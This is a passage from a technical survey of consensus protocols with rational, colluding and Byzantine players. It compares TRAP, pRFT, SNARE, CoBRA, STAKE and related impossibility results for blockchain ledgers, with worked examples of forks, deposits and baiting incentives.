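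Bei and colleagues do allow collusion, but their colluders are more cautious. They regard a failure of consensus as a disaster and deviate from the protocol only if consensus would survive every possible pattern of crashes. Within that limit, they deviate if at least one pattern gives one of them a better result. All colluders share a favourite value.

The positive results depend on this caution. Bei and colleagues prove that if players may risk a failure of consensus, no protocol for three or more values withstands even one rational player and one crash. Their argument also removes messages one at a time, but it doesn't require fairness. For cautious players, they construct a deterministic protocol that withstands two colluders and a randomised one that withstands n − 1, each with up to n − 1 crashes.

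A protocol that withstands cautious colluders may become vulnerable when fewer crashes are possible. Bei and colleagues give an example with five players, in which players 2, 4 and 5 collude. Players stop sending messages to anyone who seems to have crashed, so player 2 may never learn the decision if it feigns a crash. If up to four players may crash, player 2 doesn't take that risk, because both of its partners could crash before telling it the decision. If at most two may crash and player 1 already has, at least one partner will survive to tell player 2 the decision, so it can safely feign a crash.

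The positive results also require colluders to communicate only through the protocol's ordinary rounds. An extra private round after each ordinary one lets colluders check whether a lie is safe before they tell it. Bei and colleagues show that this is enough to defeat every protocol with at least three players, even if only two collude and only one crash is possible.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under this theorem, if a rule chooses among at least three options, each of which can win, and nobody can gain by misstating a preference, then the rule must always follow the same person's preference. Bei and colleagues infer that every pattern of crashes has a "dictator", a player whose favourite value always wins.

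Suppose player 1 is the dictator when nobody crashes. If it crashed at the start, the others would never learn its favourite, so someone else would have to be the dictator. We can remove player 1's messages, starting from the last round and working backwards, until removing one more would change the dictator. In the simplest case, player 1's final message goes only to player 2.

If player 3 becomes the dictator when that message is lost, players 1 and 2 can collude to keep player 1 as dictator by having player 2 claim to have received it. To prevent this, the protocol must make player 2 the new dictator. But player 2 can then collude with player 3. When they compare the messages they received after the round, they find that only player 2 heard from player 1, so player 1 must have crashed. Player 2 can safely deny having received the message and become the dictator, and both colluders get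 the value they prefer. A similar choice of partners works if player 1's last messages went to several players.

Without the private round, player 2 couldn't be sure that player 1 had crashed. If player 1 were still running, its next message would expose player 2's lie, and the others could punish player 2 by refusing to decide. Real colluders can easily arrange a private channel, so the impossibility result describes them better than the positive results do. The impossibility result is also stronger because it assumes cautious colluders, and bolder ones would have more ways to cheat.

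Bei and colleagues also state the result for randomised protocols, but Halpern and Vilaça question that part. A randomised protocol can choose its dictator at random instead of having a fixed one, as Halpern and Vilaça's own lottery does. Halpern and Vilaça did not check which of the later results still hold given this objection. The impossibility for two colluders and one crash is therefore established for deterministic protocols with at least three possible values, but the published proof does not settle the randomised case.

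## Byzantine faults combined with players who gain from disagreement

In a network that anyone can join, some players may be Byzantine while others want a fork so they can spend coins twice. In 2020, attackers forked two cryptocurrencies, double-spending about $70,000 in Bitcoin Gold and $5.6 million in Ethereum Classic. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli cite these attacks as motivation for TRAP, a consensus protocol that pays conspirators to betray one another before a fork succeeds.

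TRAP works under partial synchrony, and its rational players may collude with the Byzantine ones. The rational players are fork-seekers, with the same preferences as in the crash model. A successful fork earns the coalition a total of G, which the k rational players share equally because the model assumes that Byzantine players give up their shares to recruit them.

### Why some conspirators must defect

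Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli require the protocol to tolerate t0 = ⌈n/3⌉ − 1 Byzantine players when everyone else is honest, so its quorum can be at most n − t0. They prove that such a protocol needs a baiting strategy to withstand coalitions of k rational and t Byzantine players that make up at least a third of all players (n ≤ 3(k + t)).

The proof works by counting votes in a split network. Suppose n = 7, so t0 = 2 and q = 5. Players 1 to 4 are honest, players 5 and 6 are rational, and player 7 is Byzantine. The network separates players 1 and 2, who hold A, from players 3 and 4, who hold B. Players 5 to 7 send votes for A to the first pair and votes for B to the second. Each pair counts five votes, so the protocol forks. If one of these three players refuses to take part, each pair has only four votes.

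In general, suppose m members of the coalition withdraw their support. If the honest players split evenly, each side then has (n − k − t)/2 + (k + t − m) votes. This is less than n − t0 when

m > (k + t − n)/2 + t0.

For the seven players, the right-hand side is 0, so one baiter is enough.

### How a conspirator exposes the plot

TRAP starts by running an existing consensus protocol, such as Polygraph, that exposes at least t0 + 1 double voters after any disagreement. The outcome is only a "predecision". To turn it into a decision, the players go through a second phase:

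1. Each player broadcasts an encrypted message, which contains either a fingerprint of its predecision or proofs of fraud. Nobody can tell which.
2. Once a player has received n − t0 of these messages, it broadcasts a list of them.
3. Once it has received n − t0 lists, it broadcasts the key to its own message.
4. If n − t0 of the opened messages match its predecision, it decides. If a message contains valid proofs of fraud, the players exclude the exposed cheats and pick one baiter at random to receive a reward. The other cheats lose their deposits, and a fixed rule selects one of the two conflicting values.

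Suppose the seven players have reached conflicting predecisions and player 6, the baiter, wants to betray the plot. Each honest pair again needs five messages to finish. Player 6 sends nothing at first, so each pair has only four and must wait. While they wait, player 6 collects the signed votes behind both predecisions, which prove that players 5, 6 and 7 voted twice. It then sends these proofs in its encrypted message. When the players open it, players 5 and 7 lose their deposits, player 6 collects the reward, and all four honest players decide on the same value.

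The encryption stops other conspirators from copying the baiter. If player 6 published its proofs openly, player 7 could submit the same proofs and claim a share of the reward. TRAP accepts a baiter as a candidate only if its encrypted message appears on at least t0 + 1 of the lists from step 2. By the time player 6 reveals its key, player 7 can no longer get a message onto enough lists.

### How large the deposit must be

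Each player posts a deposit L, and the reward is R = t0 · L. A disagreement exposes at least t0 + 1 cheats, so the deposits of the losers cover the reward and honest players pay nothing. If m players bait, one wins R and each of the others loses L. A player that expects exactly m − 1 others to bait will join them if

R/m − (m − 1)L/m > G/k,

which simplifies to

L > mG / (k(t0 − m + 1)).

Suppose a fork among the seven players is worth 8 in total, or 4 to each rational player. The deposit must then be larger than 2. With a deposit of 2.1, the reward is 4.2, so player 6 earns more by exposing the fork than by completing it. If player 5 baits too, each of them expects (4.2 − 2.1)/2, or 1.05, but a player that still tried to fork would lose 2.1. Baiting is therefore better than forking whatever the other rational player does. Without the encryption, player 7 could threaten to copy player 6's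 proofs. That would reduce player 6's expected payoff from baiting to 1.05, so player 6 would prefer the fork.

Like its counterpart for crashes, the theorem that baiting is necessary doesn't account for deposits that the protocol confiscates after a successful fork. In the example, a deposit above 4 would make forking unprofitable without any baiting. In *SNARE*, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh prove for a related protocol that punishment alone fails if the loss it can inflict has an upper limit but the gain from a fork doesn't. But in that case, a deposit with an upper limit can't fund a large enough bait either.

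Baiting requires a smaller deposit than later punishment, here just over 2 instead of 4, because the winner collects the deposits of several cheats. It also takes effect before the fork succeeds, so there are no victims to compensate and the cheats have less time to withdraw their money.

TRAP's bait may also tempt rational players to stage a fork. If players 5 and 6 persuade player 7 to join them and then expose the plot, one of them wins 4.2 and the other loses 2.1, so the pair gains 2.1 at player 7's expense. The strict version of robustness that Abraham and colleagues proposed in 2006 rules this out, but TRAP uses the weaker version. The honest players still agree and lose nothing. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli doubt that Byzantine players would give away their deposits without doing any damage.

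TRAP's guarantee holds under the same condition as Huntsman's,

n > max(3k/2 + 3t, 2(k + t)).

The condition n > 2(k + t) prevents the coalition from creating more than two branches. It also ensures that once the players have excluded the exposed cheats, the coalition makes up less than a third of the remaining players, so they can agree on a winner. The condition n > 3k/2 + 3t ensures that both sides of a fork depend on enough rational players, since Byzantine players may refuse the bait. With ten players, TRAP can withstand a coalition of four if at most two of them are Byzantine.

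All of this assumes that rational players dislike a halt. If four of the ten players want one, they can cause it by withholding their messages in either phase, and a baiter then has nothing to expose.

### When a single baiter changes nothing

Srivastava and Gujar object that TRAP has another equilibrium, in which the rational players carry out the fork. They state in Theorem 3 that this equilibrium exists when k > 2 + t0 − t, because coalitions this large can fork the protocol even if one member defects.

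Suppose n = 19, with k = 7 rational players and t = 2 Byzantine players. Then t0 = 6 and q = 13, and TRAP's bound holds because n exceeds both 3k/2 + 3t = 16.5 and 2(k + t) = 18. The ten honest players split into two groups of five. If all nine other players conspire, each group counts 14 votes. If one conspirator baits, each group counts 13 and the fork still succeeds. If two bait, each group counts only 12 and the fork fails.

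Suppose the fork is worth 70, or 10 to each rational player. The deposit must then be larger than 4. A deposit of 5 makes the reward 30. The payoffs for one rational player are as follows.

| Other rational players who bait | Payoff from supporting the fork | Expected payoff from baiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 2 | −5 | 6.7 |

TRAP's formula for the deposit covers the middle row, where exactly one other player baits. In the top row, a lone baiter can't stop the fork, so it receives neither the reward nor a share of the gain. If everyone expects the others to support the fork, nobody wants to bait. Srivastava and Gujar argue that players would favour this equilibrium over the honest one because it pays them more.

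The objection applies only to groups of at least nineteen players, the smallest size at which TRAP's bound allows a coalition that can still cause a fork if one member defects. With ten players, a coalition within the bound has at most four members, and it can cause a fork only if all of them take part.

The forking equilibrium is also fragile if players can make side agreements. It is stable against single defectors, but two rational players who agree to bait together expect 12.5 each instead of 10. Players who can organise a conspiracy of nine can presumably also make an agreement between two.

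Repeated play could sustain the conspiracy. Srivastava and Gujar suggest a "grim trigger", under which the conspirators abandon all cooperation once anyone baits. Suppose a fork in every round pays each rational player 10. With a discount factor of δ, forking forever is worth 10/(1 − δ), which exceeds a single payment of 12.5 if δ is above 0.2. By the same reasoning, the grim trigger could sustain forks among the seven players, where one baiter is enough. Forking forever is worth 4/(1 − δ) there, which exceeds the reward of 4.2 if δ is above about 0.05.

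Although Srivastava and Gujar mention the grim trigger in their proof sketch, their full proof compares payoffs in only one round. The repeated version also requires the cheats to remain in the protocol after each fork. Every fork among the nineteen players leaves proofs of fraud against at least seven of them, and if the honest players expel those seven, the two remaining conspirators can't cause another fork. Repeated decisions are also a problem for TRAP. Its designers need an upper limit on G to set the deposit, but *CoBRA* and a paper by Avarikioti and colleagues both point out that a ledger has no such limit.

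Conspirators can also use side deposits to discourage betrayal. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) describes a coalition in which each member posts a side deposit and loses it if any member is slashed. A member has no net gain from reporting the others if the deposit is at least as large as the rewards the member could collect by doing so. Among the seven players, a side deposit of 4.2 would cancel player 6's reward.

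Their full attack requires a much larger coalition than TRAP is meant to withstand. Members first register their willingness to attack, which is not evidence of double voting. They vote twice only if enough have registered to finalise two conflicting blocks by themselves and to keep slashing transactions out of both branches until they have withdrawn their deposits. With ten players and q = 7, the full attack takes seven members, while a fork alone takes four. Chung and Liu-Zhang call the construction idealised. But smaller coalitions might still be able to use the side deposits if a separate ledger held them and checked the proofs of fraud.

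### A larger quorum instead of a bait

Srivastava and Gujar designed their own protocol, pRFT, for players who seek forks, with t < n/4 and k + t < n/2. It doesn't rely on conspirators betraying one another. The design bound is t0 = ⌈n/4⌉ − 1, and the quorum q is again n − t0. With ten players, t0 is 2 and q is 8.

A player that receives eight votes for the leader's block broadcasts a "commit" message with those votes attached. After receiving eight commit messages, it tentatively accepts the block and broadcasts its collection of commit messages. The players then search one another's collections for double signatures. If they find that more than t0 players double-signed, they publish the proofs, confiscate the deposits and abandon the round. Otherwise, they finalise the block once they have collections from eight players. Honest players gather the evidence, so the protocol doesn't need to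 pay rational players to do so.

In pRFT, the quorum already rules out forks, though Srivastava and Gujar present the deposits as the reason rational players follow the protocol. Any two quorums of n − t0 players share at least n − 2t0 members. Since t0 is less than n/4, this is more than half of all players, while the coalition is less than half. With ten players, a fork needs six double voters, and a coalition within the bound has at most four members. Safety therefore doesn't depend on deposits or motives. The same overlap prevents players from finalising a block in one part of the network while abandoning the round in another, because each step takes n − t0 messages.

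The larger quorum makes silence more effective. With ten players, three silent ones can halt pRFT, so if two Byzantine players stay silent, a single rational player can halt it by also staying silent. Srivastava and Gujar avoid this in their proof of liveness by assuming that the rational players lose from a halt. In the introduction to their two-page version, they say that pRFT handles type 3 players, who gain from a halt. This must be a slip, since they list consensus with such players as impossible in the same paper and later give the result for type 1.

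The success of pRFT also shows how much the theorem on baiting depends on the required Byzantine tolerance. If designers know how many Byzantine players to expect, they can set q = n − t. Fork-seekers will vote when they can't cause a fork, so the protocol keeps running even if all t Byzantine players are silent. A coalition of k + t can't fork it if

n > 3t + k.

The condition n > 3t + k matches Basilic's limit for deceitful players and holds for every combination of t and k that TRAP or pRFT is proved to withstand. TRAP's requirement, n > 3k/2 + 3t, is stricter. pRFT requires 2t and k + t each to be less than n/2, so their sum, 3t + k, is less than n.

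In the seven-player example, setting q = 6 prevents the coalition of three from causing a fork, even without baiting. But the protocol halts if two players are silent, whereas TRAP with q = 5 continues. TRAP's deposits and extra phase therefore allow a lower quorum, which makes the protocol harder to halt. This advantage matters when designers can't tell in advance whether they will face many silent Byzantine players or a large coalition of fork-seekers.

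With three Byzantine players among ten, the quorum can be at most 7, so those three and a single fork-seeker can together fork the protocol. Neither pRFT's bound nor TRAP's original bound covers this case. Srivastava and Gujar list the whole range n/4 ≤ t < n/3 as open for ledgers.

### SNARE

*SNARE*, a March 2026 draft marked as work in progress, adapts TRAP to protocols that tolerate fewer Byzantine players in return for faster decisions. These protocols use n = 5f + 1 players and a quorum of 4f + 1 to tolerate f Byzantine players. For example, with f = 2, there are 11 players and the quorum is 9.

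Any two quorums of this size share at least 3f + 1 players, or seven of eleven. A coalition of f + 1 can still create conflicting predecisions if the protocol needs more than one attempt. Suppose three of the eleven players cheat. In the first attempt, everyone votes for A, but the network lets only one honest player see nine votes, and that player predecides A. In the next attempt, the three cheaters switch to B. They and six honest players who never saw a quorum for A cast a total of nine votes for B.

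SNARE adds a final round after all these attempts. Each player broadcasts its predecision with the votes that support it, and decides once it has 4f + 1 matching messages. Since this round happens only once per decision, cheating players can't exploit a move from one attempt to the next. Two conflicting quorums would now require 3f + 1 players to vote twice. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh conclude that up to 3f colluders, about 60% of the players, can't cause a fork even if nobody has posted a deposit. The result doesn't depend on the colluders' payoffs, and any protocol with n = 5f + 1 can add the round, which takes one extra message delay.

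However, the draft's description of this round has a gap. A player that sees valid votes for two conflicting predecisions chooses between them by a fixed rule, without waiting for a quorum. In the example, seven honest players and three cheats can report B. One honest player might receive nine of these reports and decide B. Another, with fewer than nine reports for B, might hear from the player that predecided A, apply the fixed rule and decide A. The protocol would then fork with only three cheats. The proof rules out two conflicting quorums but doesn't cover a quorum for one value alongside a fixed-rule decision for the other. The protocol needs a rule that never overrides a value for which a player may already have a quorum.

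For larger coalitions, SNARE uses TRAP's encrypted messages and deposits. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh claim that this raises the tolerable coalition to about 73% of the players, provided that at most a fifth of all players are Byzantine. With 101 players, at most 20 may be Byzantine, and the largest tolerable coalition is 74. A fork exposes at least 61 cheats, whom the other players exclude before choosing the winner of the reward. Of the 40 players who remain, at most 13 belong to the coalition, just under a third. If the coalition had one more member, the players could no longer be sure of agreeing on the winner.

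The deposits are small because each baiter can win 60 of them. If a fork is worth $10 million and the coalition has 65 members, 45 of them rational, each player needs to deposit about $11,500. If the coalition has 74 members, it could create three branches, and each player needs to deposit about $48,000.

Srivastava and Gujar's objection applies to most of this range. A single baiter can prevent the fork only against coalitions of 61 or 62, and against a coalition of 65 it takes three. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh show that baiting is the best choice for a player that expects two others to bait, but they don't rule out the equilibrium in which nobody does.

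The draft also revises TRAP's original bound. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh argue that conspirators can't keep a baiter's encrypted message from the honest players, because they don't know which message contains the proofs and need all of them to complete the fork. This makes both conditions in TRAP's bound unnecessary, and the new bound is

n > max(3t, 9(k + t)/5).

With a hundred players, the largest tolerable coalition rises from 49 to 55. The new bound also allows one rational player alongside 33 Byzantine ones. The old bound excluded this combination, and no quorum size can withstand it without baiting.

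Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also used n > 2(k + t) to show that no honest player can decide its predecision after others have settled the dispute differently. The draft doesn't revisit this step, but it still appears to hold. With a coalition of 55, at least 11 members must bait, and they no longer support either value. At most 22 honest players can be unaware of the dispute. Those 22 and the other 44 conspirators have at most 66 votes, one fewer than the quorum of 67.

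SNARE's figures of 60% and 73% apply only to forks, not to silence. With 101 players, a fork needs at least 61 double voters, but 21 silent players can halt the protocol. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh rely on the underlying consensus protocol for liveness, which it guarantees for up to f Byzantine players. They add that the protocol can expel rational players who stop participating after double voting, but this doesn't help against players who have only been silent.

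## Limits for ledgers that run round after round

TRAP bases its deposits on the most a coalition can gain from a fork. On a ledger, that gain has no limit, because the coalition can keep spending the same coins on both branches for as long as the fork stays hidden. Its members may also withdraw their deposits before anyone discovers the fork, which leaves no deposits to confiscate.

*CoBRA* proves impossibility theorems based on these two observations. The theorems cover ledgers in which a block becomes final once q players have signed it, and they include clients, the shops and wallets that use the ledger but don't vote. A client accepts a payment when it sees a certificate (a set of q signatures on a block), without comparing what it sees with anyone else. *CoBRA* assumes that rational players want money and can get it only through the ledger, from fees, bribes and double-spending, so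 it classes a player with a bet outside the ledger as Byzantine.

### Deposits that leave before the fork is found

Under partial synchrony, no such ledger is secure when

t ≥ ⌈h/2⌉.

Because h = n − k − t, this is the same as n ≤ 3t + k, the condition under which fork-seekers can defeat the largest quorum that can still form when t players are silent. This vote count is familiar, but the claim that deposits can't secure a ledger under this condition is new.

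With three Byzantine players among ten, one rational player is enough to meet the condition, since h is then 6. Suppose player 7 is rational and players 8 to 10 are Byzantine. With q = 7, these four can fork the ledger while an outage splits the six honest players in half. Player 7 spends its coins at one shop on the first branch and at another on the second, and asks for its deposit back on both. If the ledger releases deposits after 30 days and the outage lasts 31, the honest players discover the double votes too late to confiscate anything.

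A longer waiting period doesn't help, and the shops can't protect themselves by waiting, because under partial synchrony an outage can outlast any period chosen in advance. The shops can't require an eighth signature either, because three silent players could then block every payment. Ruling out outages longer than 30 days means assuming a form of synchrony, and *CoBRA* avoids the result by making an assumption of this kind.

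This proof compares forking with honest voting, but not with betrayal. Player 7 might earn more by exposing the three Byzantine players in return for their deposits. The revised bound for TRAP in *SNARE* does allow one rational player alongside three Byzantine ones among ten, for a single decision. *CoBRA* deals with baiting in a separate theorem, which applies when nothing limits the coins that rational players can spend, the bribes that clients can offer or the rewards that players can earn. No ledger is then secure if

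q ≤ t + k + ⌊h/2⌋,

which means that the coalition has enough votes for a fork.

Suppose each deposit is $1 million and q = 7. A reward of seven deposits can't tempt a player who expects to double-spend more than $7 million. Some players may own that much. A poorer player can spend what it has on both branches, earn it back in voting rewards and spend it again, until the total exceeds $7 million.

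The proof allows this because partial synchrony doesn't limit how long an outage can last, but earning the money back is hardly practical. A player with $500,000 to spend who earns $50,000 a year in rewards would need a 130-year outage. The theorem is more worrying for ledgers where some players already hold, or can borrow, much more than they have deposited.

Designers who expect fewer Byzantine players can still prevent forks with a larger quorum, and *CoBRA* relies on rewards to keep the rational players voting.

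### Certificates that no honest player has seen

Under synchrony, honest players learn of conflicting certificates within a known time, so the ledger can hold deposits for long enough. But this helps only if an honest player has seen the certificates. *CoBRA* proves that when clients only read certificates, no such ledger is secure if

t ≥ h,

which is the same as n ≤ 2t + k. (The theorem is printed with the condition t + k ≥ h, which would rule out the paper's own protocol. Its proof requires t + k ≥ q, and since q is at most n − t, t ≥ h is sufficient.)

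If three of ten players are Byzantine and four are rational, their coalition of seven can sign certificates without any honest player. Suppose each rational player pays the same $20,000 to a hundred shops, and the coalition gives each shop a different block with seven valid signatures. Each rational player receives $2 million worth of goods for $20,000, which more than covers the loss of a $1 million deposit. If the deposit were larger, the coalition could cheat more shops.

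Waiting doesn't protect a shop, because no honest player knows about the conflicting blocks and the shops don't talk to each other. With three rational players instead of four, the coalition has only six signatures, so every certificate needs an honest signer, and honest signers pass on what they have seen.

For ten players, three of whom are Byzantine, and clients who only read certificates, the theorems give these limits:

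| Rational players k | Honest players h | Partial synchrony | Synchrony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | Possible | Possible |
| 1 to 3 | 6 to 4 | Impossible | Possible |
| 4 or more | 3 or fewer | Impossible | Impossible |

### Limiting what a fork can earn

*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, by Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, examines when a ledger can make an attack costly by confiscating the attackers' deposits while honest players keep theirs. Its impossibility proof is the basis for *CoBRA*'s theorem on withdrawn deposits. According to *CoBRA*, Budish and colleagues also propose a method for punishing double voters when at most six of ten players misbehave, and prove that no such method exists when seven do. The punishment ensures that attackers lose money, but not that they lose more than they gain, because the analysis leaves out the coins that attackers move while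 the ledger is running.

The gain is hard to limit if the ledger confirms payments quickly. Suppose messages usually take seconds but may take up to an hour, a bound written Δ* in *CoBRA*. During that hour, the network can keep two groups apart just as it can under partial synchrony, and the coalition can double-spend more than its deposits. *CoBRA* proves that a ledger facing a coalition large enough to fork it must wait this extra hour before confirming each payment, unless something limits the sums involved. A ledger that would otherwise confirm payments in five seconds would need an hour and five seconds.

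*CoBRA*'s protocol limits the total value of recent payments that can be finalised. Honest players finalise any block that is at least an hour old if they have seen no conflict. They finalise blocks from the past hour only up to a total payment value of D, the size of one deposit. They sign finality votes for the blocks they finalise, and clients accept a payment once seven players have signed. If D is $1 million, the ledger can confirm $1 million of recent payments without delay, and the rest have to wait.

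A cap of one deposit is just low enough to make forking unprofitable. Suppose three Byzantine and three rational players fork a ledger of ten. Each branch needs a vote from a different honest player, so the six can create four branches with the four honest players' votes. By spending the same $1 million on all four branches, they gain $3 million. Even if the Byzantine players give up their shares, each rational player gains $1 million but loses a $1 million deposit, and so breaks even. *CoBRA* assumes that a rational player follows the protocol in a tie.

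The guarantee allows three Byzantine players, and there are already three. An outside bet worth a few thousand dollars would make the fork profitable for a rational player, who would then count as a fourth Byzantine player under the model.

Deposits must stay locked for more than two hours in this example. A conflicting block may appear almost an hour after the first one, and news of it may take another hour to reach everyone.

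The cap can rise when more players sign, because each additional honest signer on one branch leaves fewer to support other branches. If eight of the ten players sign blocks on a branch within the hour, the cap rises to $1.5 million. With nine signers it is $3 million, and with ten there is no cap. In large groups, the cap disappears once about five sixths of the players sign, and participation on the Cosmos blockchain is almost always above that level. At Cosmos's median daily volume, clients would have moved about $180,000 during its longest period of low participation, while the smallest deposit of an active player was about $470,000. The cap would therefore not have delayed average traffic, but a single large payment could exceed it.

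Players must also be able to tell how much money a block moves. This is easy for a ledger's own coins but hard for other tokens and contracts. *CoBRA* suggests that clients state a value for such transactions, and that recipients who disagree wait two hours.

If four to six of the ten players are Byzantine, they can fork the ledger regardless of the cost. *CoBRA* then aims to repay the victims. Honest players stop finalising blocks when they see the conflict, and the fork exposes at least four cheats. After excluding these cheats, the honest players are a majority of those who remain. They agree on a list of all blocks that clients may have accepted, carry out the payments on every branch and use the confiscated deposits to cover the double-spent coins. The deposits are enough because the cheats forfeit at least four of them, while the victims lose coins worth at most three.

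Nothing comparable protects clients from a halt, as *CoBRA* accepts.

### STAKE's claim under partial synchrony

Naderi and Gramoli (2026) claim in *STAKE* that their ledger protocol works under partial synchrony with only ⌊n/3⌋ + 1 honest players. In a group of ten, that means four honest, three Byzantine and three rational players, a combination that *CoBRA* rules out.

STAKE repeats a procedure similar to TRAP's for every block, with encrypted proofs of fraud. It divides the cheats' deposits equally among all who betray the coalition, instead of rewarding one at random. It also bars the betrayers from voting for a while, so they can't immediately start another attack.

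Let s be each player's deposit and ℓ its liquid funds, the coins it is free to spend. Naderi and Gramoli model the network as a disk with honest players spread evenly over it. To split off part of the disk, attackers must delay all messages that cross two of its radii. If they succeed at each radius independently with probability p, they can fork the ledger with probability p².

If all rational players betray the coalition and the protocol catches all t Byzantine players, each betrayer receives ts/k. If all rational players support the fork instead, each loses s. When the Byzantine players pass on their gains as bribes, each rational player can also expect to gain p²(1 + t/k)ℓ. Betrayal pays more if

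ts/k > p²(1 + t/k)ℓ − s, which simplifies to s/ℓ > p².

With p = 0.1, a player with $1 million in liquid funds must deposit slightly more than $10,000. With p = 0.001, a deposit of slightly more than $1 is enough.

*CoBRA*'s theorem on baiting assumes that nothing limits liquid funds, so it doesn't apply to a protocol that ties them to deposits. But such a limit is difficult to enforce, because a player could keep most of its money in an account that the rule doesn't cover, or borrow just before the attack. Naderi and Gramoli have in mind regulated ledgers that check who their players are, yet their model also assumes that nobody can tell whether several accounts belong to the same player.

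A limit on what a player holds at one moment also doesn't limit what it can gain during a long outage. A double-spender can buy goods on both branches, resell them for coins and then double-spend those coins too. *CoBRA*'s cap avoids this by limiting the value that players finalise in each window, whoever owns the coins.

The small value of p is even harder to reconcile with partial synchrony. Naderi and Gramoli let the adversary control all message delays until the network stabilises, so it can cut the network wherever it likes and p should be 1. The six attackers in the example could then create four branches, and with bribes each rational player would gain 6ℓ. Betrayal would pay more only if s > 6ℓ − s, so the deposit would have to be more than three times the player's liquid funds. If players could also withdraw their deposits during the outage, the deposit would have to be more than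 six times those funds. The paper doesn't consider withdrawals because it treats deposits as constant.

Naderi and Gramoli defend a small p by noting that internet traffic can take many routes and that they know of no successful double-spending attack on Bitcoin since 2013. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary conditions. But a ledger that relies on a small p is secure only while large outages are rare and attackers can't cause them at will, which is a stronger assumption than partial synchrony.

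The formula also understates the risk under the paper's own assumptions. It uses the chance that two particular cuts succeed, but attackers may make m attempts per block as long as mp is below about 1.1. With p = 0.1 and ten attempts, at least two cuts succeed about 26% of the time, compared with 1% in the formula. The attackers can then expect to double-spend about 35% of their liquid funds per block, so the deposit must be at least 35% of those funds instead of 1%.

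Srivastava and Gujar's objection to TRAP also applies here, even with only ten players. If the six attackers create two branches, each branch gets two honest votes and the coalition's six, for a total of eight, one more than it needs. A lone betrayer can't stop this fork and may not qualify for the reward. The proof compares the payoff when all rational players betray with the payoff when none do, so it doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which each player supports the fork because the others do.

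Naderi and Gramoli's figure of four honest players also doesn't account for players who want to halt the protocol. The protocol waits for messages from n − t0 players, so one such player can stop it by staying silent along with three Byzantine players. To prove termination, Naderi and Gramoli assume that rational players keep broadcasting whether or not they betray the coalition. Players in their game can betray, collude, attack or commit to a block, but they can't choose to stay silent. The model also leaves out transaction fees, so players earn nothing by voting.

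A Byzantine player may send its encrypted message and later withhold the key that decrypts it. The termination proof contains only the statement that a similar argument covers the keys, with no account of what players do when a key is missing.

### Safety without honest voters

Avarikioti and colleagues still assume synchrony but change what clients do. In their November 2026 model, no voting player is honest. In a group of ten, three are Byzantine and seven are rational, and all may collude. Clients send every certificate they see to full nodes, which are computers that store and forward certificates but have no votes or deposits. At least one full node must be honest and online from the start, but nobody needs to know which one.

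Suppose messages take at most two seconds. A client that receives a certificate for block A at noon forwards it at once and waits four seconds. The honest full node has the certificate within two seconds, and every online client has it within two more. The client accepts A at four seconds past noon if it has seen no conflicting certificate.

Suppose another client receives a certificate for a conflicting block B one second after noon. It can't accept B until five seconds past noon, and by then it has heard about A. Whichever certificate arrives first, the client that received the later one learns of the conflict before accepting its block. Two honest clients therefore never accept conflicting ledgers, whatever the voters do. A client that was offline asks the full nodes for past certificates when it returns, and the four-second wait is long enough for the request and the reply.

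Each assumption gets around a different impossibility result. Avarikioti and colleagues take the one about offline clients from earlier work.

| Assumption | Impossibility it avoids |
|---|---|
| Messages arrive within a known time | Under partial synchrony, no ledger is secure when n ≤ 3t + k |
| Clients forward certificates and wait | Clients who only read certificates aren't safe when n ≤ 2t + k, even under synchrony |
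| One honest full node is always online | Clients who go offline can't have both safety and liveness once half the voters are adversarial |

The honest full node is a weaker requirement than an honest voter, because an honest voter could also store and forward certificates. But each client must check every transaction itself, because seven dishonest players might sign a block that spends coins nobody owns, and such a block need not conflict with any other.

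To keep clients safe, the method permanently freezes any client that sees a fork (two conflicting ledgers), so the client accepts neither ledger nor anything built on them. At least four players must double vote to cause a freeze, so the three Byzantine players need at least one rational partner. That partner loses its deposit, so the adversary must pay it nearly that amount. Avarikioti and colleagues therefore guarantee that no client freezes if the adversary's own funds are at most one deposit minus the largest possible fees from a block.

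The trader who bet against the ledger could afford more than that. If one bribed partner were enough, the trader would lose three $1 million deposits and pay the partner about $1 million. The bet in the earlier example earned $6 million, so the trader would still make about $2 million. Clients would permanently lose access to the ledger, although none would have accepted a double-spent coin.

With a fixed group of voters, clients can stay offline as long as they like. But most ledgers replace their voters from time to time and eventually return the deposits of those who leave. Suppose a new group of voters takes over every day, and each group's deposits stay locked for 30 days after its day ends. A client whose last confirmed block is no more than 30 days old keeps both safety and liveness, but one that has been away longer may not.

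Once the old voters have their deposits back, an adversary can pay them any small sum to sign a different last block for their day. In this block, control of the ledger passes to new voters whose keys the adversary holds, so the adversary can write the rest of the false history alone. A client that went offline before the handover receives the true history from an honest full node and the false one from a dishonest one. Both histories carry valid signatures from the last voters the client knows.

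The client would see the same evidence if the two histories had swapped roles, so any rule that picks the true history in one case picks the false one in the other. Under Avarikioti and colleagues' protocol, the client confirms neither history, which keeps it safe but leaves it unable to use the ledger. They prove that if each group of voters can choose the next, no safe protocol that keeps working for clients who are always online can also guarantee progress to a client in this position.

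In deployed ledgers, returning clients are supposed to get a recent checkpoint, so they must trust whoever supplies it. In the ledger protocol Ouroboros Genesis, honest voters instead erase their old keys, but a rational voter who might later sell a signature has no reason to erase theirs.
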